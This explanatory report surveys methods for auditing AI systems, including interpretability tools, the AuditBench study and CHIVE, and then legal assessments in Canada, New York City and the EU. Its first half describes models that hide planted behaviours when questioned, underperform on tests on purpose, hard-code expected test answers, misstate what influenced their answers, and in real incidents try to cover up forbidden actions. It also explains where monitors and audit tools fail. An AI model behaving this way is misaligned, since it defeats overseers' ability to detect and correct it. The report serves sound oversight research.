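*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose the reasoning that shaped their answers. The researchers insert a passage into a model's reasoning that tells it to leave an obvious item out of its answer and gives a reason. In one version the model should avoid Einstein because it hates humans, and in another because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted reasoning changes the models' answers, but they don't report it. An auditor who asks a chatbot why it left something out may therefore get a false account, even when the real reason is in its reasoning trace.

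Asking a model directly what influenced it can be just as uninformative. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on forum posts whose writers ask whether they have behaved badly. In each of 300 cases, a user added an opinion and the model agreed with it. The opinion had changed the model's answer in half of the cases and made no difference in the other half. When asked whether removing the opinion would change its answer, the small model Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never did.

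Training helped the small model. After about 37,000 examples drawn from other kinds of prompt, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. But Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model with no such training, scored 67 and 12 per cent just from reading the same conversations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models on identical data to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, so this test gave no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. An earlier study of the same two models did find an advantage in self-prediction, in a narrower test.

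Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), cited by Karvonen and colleagues, concludes that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because explanations can be informative on average and still omit the one influence an auditor is looking for.

Models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring as they improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models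 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Turning internal activity into words

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. These lists carry the information the model is working with, but a person can't read them.

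A sparse autoencoder takes one activation, *x*, and rewrites it as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction *dᵢ* and a strength *fᵢ*, which is zero or positive. In a common version, training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

‖*x* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises active features, with a weight set by λ, so most strengths end up at zero. Another model then typically labels each feature based on passages that activate it. The auditor sees a list of labels for each token, such as "AI regulation" or "criticism of government". This list can mislead because the features leave out part of the activation or a label misdescribes its feature.

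Researchers turned to this method because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones, so researchers have to separate the concepts first. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributing the famous examples mostly to old network designs and weak tools. The essay reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in one image model's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata reports similar success with language models but calls the theory a working hypothesis. If it is right, auditors could study neurons directly.

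Sparse autoencoders can also help compare two versions of a model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers studied a model before and after a harmful round of training, starting with the features whose activity had changed most.

Newer tools produce sentences instead of labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions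 for being true when read as ordinary English. Even so, the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised a test, although the text it wrote did not. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor chooses part of a conversation and asks the oracle, for example, what the other model is trying to achieve there.

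### The auditing game

It is hard to tell whether such tools reveal hidden behaviour, because nobody knows what is hidden in a real model. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind with human teams. A red team trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. It then gave the model and a sample of its training data to four blue teams. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had learned and asked them for its root cause. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective. In a different game, investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately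 did badly on tests.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate Anthropic's model with the planted behaviour, those with the natural-language autoencoder found the root cause more often than those without it. The agents with the autoencoder could find it without seeing the training data.

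### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Testing tools on a single model with a planted behaviour reveals little about how well they work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 such models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

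The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy, so the researchers added two kinds of training to prevent this. The weaker kind taught the models replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger kind also penalised replies that revealed it. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

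The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 tool configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to submit ten guesses, and a judge model counted the attempt as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts per model in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

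Black-box tools were the most successful. Text completion gives the model the start of a document, without the usual chat format, and lets it continue. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling forces the model's reply to begin with words the agent chooses. Each method had a plain version, in which the agent ran one prompt at a time, and a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once.

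| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain version of any of the three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering, in the last row, is a white-box method that adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to push its replies in some direction. The other white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, a second kind of steering meant to draw out disclosures, and the logit lens, which estimates the model's likely next words partway through its computation.

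White-box tools helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. Among models with the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

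White-box tools helped the agent investigate a model that expressed scepticism about AI laws. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. An activation oracle raised this to 14, but two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15. For the model that was kind to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. User sampling helped because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

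The best tool averaged 58 per cent, but results varied widely between models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, probably because completing a document resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of these models best resembles a future system with a hidden behaviour of its own, so neither figure can be used to predict success in a real audit.

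### Why useful evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the tools without the agents. In one test, a judge model that knew the planted behaviour decided whether a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not improve the agents' results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arose because agents made little use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often made it begin with words it would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools did better largely because they didn't leave these choices to the agent.

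Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were usually irrelevant. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Agents misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

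Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap. Human auditors face a similar problem, though, because clues are easier to recognise when the answer is already known. A tool's standalone score therefore overstates its value to an investigator who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is.

AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent had this information and was allowed ten guesses. An auditor of the lender's chatbot wouldn't know whether it had a hidden behaviour, and would need to know how often the same procedure wrongly flags a harmless model.

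### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. Their program, CHIVE, explains language models and needs only black-box access.

In the main example, a user asked Google's model Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake, and neutral names suppressed it, because Gemma was relying on the names instead of following the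 arithmetic.

CHIVE finds and investigates such cases in four steps:

1. It collects 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. An investigating model reads the replies and flags behaviour that is unexpected and occurs at least 30 per cent of the time.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in different ways, usually 10 to 15 for the test data, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
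4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

An investigation costs about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model. Because the written explanations may be partly wrong, Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

They used these effects to test three of the tools that read internal activity: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, so they had a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimate the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The predictor worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The test included only clear-cut cases, in which the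 edit had changed the rate either by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The scores are again AUROC, which here measures how well true claims are told apart from false ones. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
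| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed more tool use and had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the instructions, but the tools still didn't help.

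The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of recovered program code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to give the same explanation when shown the fragment on its own. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about the surrounding code, so the predictor raised its estimate from 25 to 72 per cent, and Gemma did repeat the explanation.

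In another case a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The descriptions the predictor selected stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor would see "parameter names" and "range of values" but would still have to guess that one caused the mistake about the other.

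### Why planted and natural behaviour give different answers

Planting a behaviour through narrow training tends to leave traces that are unrelated to the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. An auditor can check which concepts are active just before the model replies and find one that doesn't appear in the text. That method fails with randomNum because the cause is in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which of many visible details mattered.

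The tasks also differed, since the agent in AuditBench had to come up with a hypothesis, while the predictor in the CHIVE test had to judge one it was given. Defenders of these tools often say that they are best at suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this adds much when the strange behaviour is already known. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In one case, a model had answered an English question in Russian because of faulty translations in its training data. For every case, both Claude models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and the result doesn't apply to searching for behaviour nobody has noticed yet, where Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can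 be valuable.

The CHIVE test covers only questions that can be answered better without an interpretability tool, by editing the prompt and running the model again. It also excludes behaviour that occurs less than 30 per cent of the time, and tools that intervene in the model instead of just reading it. Interpretability tools matter most for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones. That seems reasonable for claims about causes, but such failure has less bearing on whether a tool can detect that a model recognises a test, because detecting this doesn't require showing that it caused the behaviour.

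The most dependable of these methods for the lender's auditor may be the one that needs no access to the model's internals. If the chatbot recommends a particular loan suspiciously often, the auditor can change one detail of the customer's message at a time and count how often the chatbot still recommends that loan. Changing only the sex on loan applications would have exposed Bob's model in a similar way. The method requires someone to notice the behaviour first and to think of the right detail to change.

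### Tools in use as monitors

Developers are now using these tools for more limited purposes. Lindsey (3 December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI on people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions.

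Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still add protection by catching some cases that readers of the model's text miss. But the experiments with planted and natural behaviour give good reason to confirm an alert by another method before treating it as a finding about why the model acted.

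## How is an algorithmic assessment carried out?

Red teams and explanation engines examine how a model behaves. An algorithmic assessment can also cover why an organisation wants the model, whom it will affect and what happens when it is wrong. In an impact assessment, an organisation forecasts a system's effects before using it. A bias audit compares a system's outcomes for different groups of people. A conformity assessment checks a product against a list of legal or technical requirements, as manufacturers already do for toys and medical devices. The table describes one legal example of each.

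| | Impact assessment (Canada) | Bias audit (New York City) | Conformity assessment (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The department that will use the system | An independent auditor | The developer, sometimes with an outside body |
| What goes in | Answers about the project, the people affected and the safeguards | Records of how candidates of each sex and race fared | Technical documents, test results and quality procedures |
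| What comes out | A risk level, which determines further duties | Ratios between groups | A declaration that the system meets the requirements |
| What the public sees | The completed questionnaire | A summary with the rates and ratios | Usually a database entry and the declaration |

Some companies also commission assessments voluntarily. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* gives the example of Facebook and Google, which have commissioned human rights impact assessments of their platforms and products.

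### Canada's questionnaire

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to assess any new automated system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Administrative decisions are those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions covered at about 97. The rules apply to software that screens job applicants, and even software that only summarises a file for the official who decides. They don't apply to a chatbot that directs people to government websites, or to private companies such as the lender.

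The assessment is a scored questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Officials complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still match the system they built. The version of May 2026 has 106 questions:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
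| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards for data quality, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the government's assessment. Officials say why they want to automate the decision, whether they considered not automating it, and what would happen if they never launched the system. They state whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether they have checked for inputs that stand in for protected characteristics, as income might for sex. In the impact section, they rate the decision's possible effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain each rating. They also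 estimate how long the effects could last and whether they are reversible.

The score is calculated in three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which in whole points means 62 of 77, take 15 per cent off the raw score.
3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

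Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 92, or 54 per cent, and 61 mitigation points, which puts it at Level III. One more mitigation point would lower the score to 78.2, or 46 per cent, and move the system to Level II. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn the whole deduction without any points for consultation.

The level matters because heavier duties come with each step up. These are the main ones in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

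| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for each refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
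| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the example, that single mitigation point would determine whether a human had to make the final decision. At every level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias, monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision.

The government amended the directive in June 2025. Its summary, *Progress on AI in government*, mentions stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required a senior official's approval even at the two lowest levels. It would also have made departments record complaints and when officials overrode the system.

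The current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the same numbers of expert reviewers. The department chooses the reviewers, who must disclose conflicts of interest and normally have at least five years' relevant experience. They begin by checking the questionnaire's answers against the evidence, because a wrong answer could put the system at the wrong level. They don't have to rerun the model. The department publishes the review, or a summary, before launch, and the guide encourages it to publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

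A system that a department wrongly places at Level I, the lowest level, needs no expert review, so the people best placed to catch the mistake never see it. The instructions make such mistakes more likely because officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can make a system look less risky than it is. A few questions, such as whether the training data contain biases, let officials answer "unsure" and require them to explain.

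Publishing an assessment is a partial remedy because outsiders can then dispute particular answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment-insurance system, for example, include both the department's answers and the resulting duties. Scores are harder to compare across years because the government has repeatedly changed the criteria and the scoring, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

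### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion, but only if its output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, the output does so when the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not apply to an employer who treats the score as one of several equally important factors.

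An independent auditor must have audited the software within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use it. The auditor works from records of real candidates, or from test data if there are too few records, and calculates results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The employer publishes a summary of the audit on its website and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them.

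The central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

Suppose the lender recruits staff in New York, and its software selects 33 of 150 women and 60 of 200 men for interview. The rates are 22 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73. As a description of these 350 people, that figure is exact. As an estimate of how the software treats similar candidates in general, it is uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio:

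ln(0.733) ± 1.96 × √(1/33 − 1/150 + 1/60 − 1/200) = −0.310 ± 0.368

Converting back from logarithms gives a range of about 0.51 to 1.06. The data are compatible with software that selects women about half as often as men, and with software that slightly favours women. With ten times as many candidates and the same selection rates, the range would narrow to 0.65 to 0.82. Chance would then be a poor explanation for the gap, though the true ratio might still be just above 0.80.

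Even a precise ratio does not establish discrimination. The lender's candidates might have applied for two different jobs:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 27 of 135 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Branch adviser | 6 of 15 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 33 of 150 (22%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.73 |

The software selects men and women at the same rate for each job. The combined ratio is low because most of the women applied for the job that is harder to get. An investigator might still want to know whether the lender's advertisements had steered women toward that job, which can't be determined from the ratio.

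A ratio close to 1 doesn't rule out discrimination either. If the software lets through 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often. The median rule can also hide a gap. Men and women might be equally likely to score above the median while men take nearly all the places in the top tenth, which matters if the lender interviews only that group. The required ratios also leave out age and disability, and they don't measure whether the people selected are any better at the job.

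Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.40 can publish the result and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it may be liable under discrimination law. The 0.80 yardstick was a rule of thumb in the US federal employment guidelines of 1978. Under those guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 might mean little when the numbers were small, and a ratio above it could still matter if the difference was significant both statistically and in practice.

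### Two assessments under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed, from the "deployer", who uses it. For most systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment and some deployers must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Scoring people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it must carry out both assessments.

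In the conformity assessment, the provider checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For credit and hiring systems, the provider does this itself. It verifies its quality-management procedures, examines its technical file, and confirms that the development process and monitoring plan match that file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices where existing law requires one. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

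On the strict definition, an audit must be done by someone outside the organisation that built the model, so a lender's check of its own model is not an audit. Technical standards are meant to make such checks more exact. A provider who follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The fundamental-rights impact assessment, under Article 27, concerns the particular use of a system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers who use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe:

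- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often
- the kinds of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain

The lender would send the result to the national authority on an official template, but it wouldn't need the authority's approval to start using the system. It wouldn't have to publish the assessment either, but public authorities must put a summary of theirs in the EU database. A deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case if it updates anything that has changed.

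Neither duty applies yet. The rules for listed uses such as credit and hiring were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready.

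### What an assessment adds to a model test

Testing a model means taking the model's purpose for granted, which can be a mistake. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. An algorithm may predict the cost of patients' care without bias, but a hospital that uses the prediction to judge how ill people are will underestimate the needs of minorities, who have had less access to care and so have cost less. More testing of the cost predictions would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to ask what the hospital wants them for.

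Affected people, oversight and redress are also outside the model. Suppose the lender's scoring model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good applicants. How much harm this does depends on whether they can borrow elsewhere, whether staff can overturn the refusal, and how long an appeal takes. A model test could measure the error rate, and an impact assessment should cover the rest. The assessment's forecasts need evidence, so if the lender writes that staff will correct mistakes, an assessor should find out whether they have the time and authority to do so.

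Shen and colleagues examined which of the Canadian directive's technical criteria experts could check. Experts can measure imbalance in data if they know which group each person belongs to, and can flag abnormal outputs once somebody has chosen what to measure. They can't use technical means to settle what deserves monitoring or how much change is acceptable.

### Who decides which impacts count?

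Impact assessments are disputed mainly because the assessor often chooses which harms to list and how to rate them, and also wants the project to go ahead. A Canadian department, for example, rates how its own decisions affect people's economic interests. It might rate the effect of a three-month delay in benefits as "moderate", while a family that lives on those benefits would rate it "very high". A lender could list wrongful refusals as a harm but leave out loans to people who can't afford to repay them. Or it could list both but forget that closing its branches leaves some customers with nobody to complain to.

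There is some justification for the assessor's control, since a department knows its own programme better than outsiders do. A fixed questionnaire also stops it from ignoring awkward subjects altogether, and Canada requires written reasons for the ratings and publishes them. But whoever writes a fixed list makes part of the choice about what to assess. New York's lawmakers chose sex and race for the ratios and left out age. In Canada, an effect that no question covers adds nothing to the score.

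The choice of which impacts to assess is one of several design choices that affect whether an assessment holds anyone to account. ECNL and Data & Society's *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act* (2021) also lists who takes part, which forum they answer to, what triggers an assessment, which projects are exempt, and how far the public can comment and see the result. Canada's procedure is stronger on publication than the EU's is for private lenders, but it is weak on consultation because consultation carries so few points.

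ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls it essential to involve affected people in the EU's assessments and recommends detailed guidelines alongside the official template. The AI Act mentions involving affected groups only in its preamble, as something deployers "could" do. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU calls for extra money for public participation, a way to challenge an assessment's results, and a standing option to halt or refuse deployment if the deployer can't justify the infringement of people's rights.

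CECU's demands for a way to challenge the results and an option to stop the project seem the more important. Consultation can add a missing harm to the list, but the deployer still decides how much weight to give that harm. If an outside body could reject the assessment, the lender would have a reason to take seriously harms it would rather leave out.

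## Do legally required assessments find what they should?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. In autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for the required audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had flagged and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

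| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had no jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers published both documents. The researchers drew the sample largely from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of warehouse or restaurant staff. They also added employers already known to have published an audit, which probably raised the share. But the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

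### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

These figures don't establish mass evasion. The law covers only software that weighs heavily enough in an employer's decisions, and in practice each employer judges whether its own does. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also be breaking the law by ignoring it or by hiding a bad result. The public can't tell these cases apart, so it can confirm neither compliance nor a breach. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

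Nobody can therefore calculate a compliance rate. Even if all 14 audits from employers with jobs open in the city came from employers the law covers, the rate could be 70 per cent or 7 per cent, depending on whether the law covers 20 of the 267 employers or 200. The 14 may also overstate compliance, because some employers publish audits the law doesn't require. One posted an audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

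Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, since two employers can use the same software and have different duties. Suppose a bank gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions and each of two interviews 30 per cent. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other single criterion. A bank that weights all three equally doesn't need one. Rejected candidates can't see the weights at either bank.

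The law's drafters originally meant to cover most hiring tools but changed its scope late in the process, according to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals. SHRM quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who calls the law "absolutely toothless" because of the discretion it gives employers.

### Good results and missing ones

The 18 published audits included 13 distinct documents, because some employers posted the same audit as their software vendor. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below the 0.80 benchmark. Wright and colleagues doubt that hiring software in the city produces such even results, though it may. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.80. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an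 audit with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic categories, though nobody outside the company knows why.

An employer with a poor audit result may run less risk by breaking this law and hiding the result than by publishing it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. A published ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

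The audits also left out a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups, under the 2 per cent rule for small groups. The rule has a sound statistical purpose, since ratios for tiny groups are mostly noise, but it means that the public learns least from the audits about the smallest groups.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that selective publication is only a suspicion. But as long as it is plausible, the published ratios can't be used to estimate how biased the city's hiring software is, or whether the law has reduced discrimination. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a separate study of how such tools affect employees.

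### Two years of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had not received many complaints.

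Six months later the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

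These 17 violations are possible but unproven. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The department had found the 32 companies through lists of employers with published audits, so its review provides no information about the much larger number of employers that had published none.

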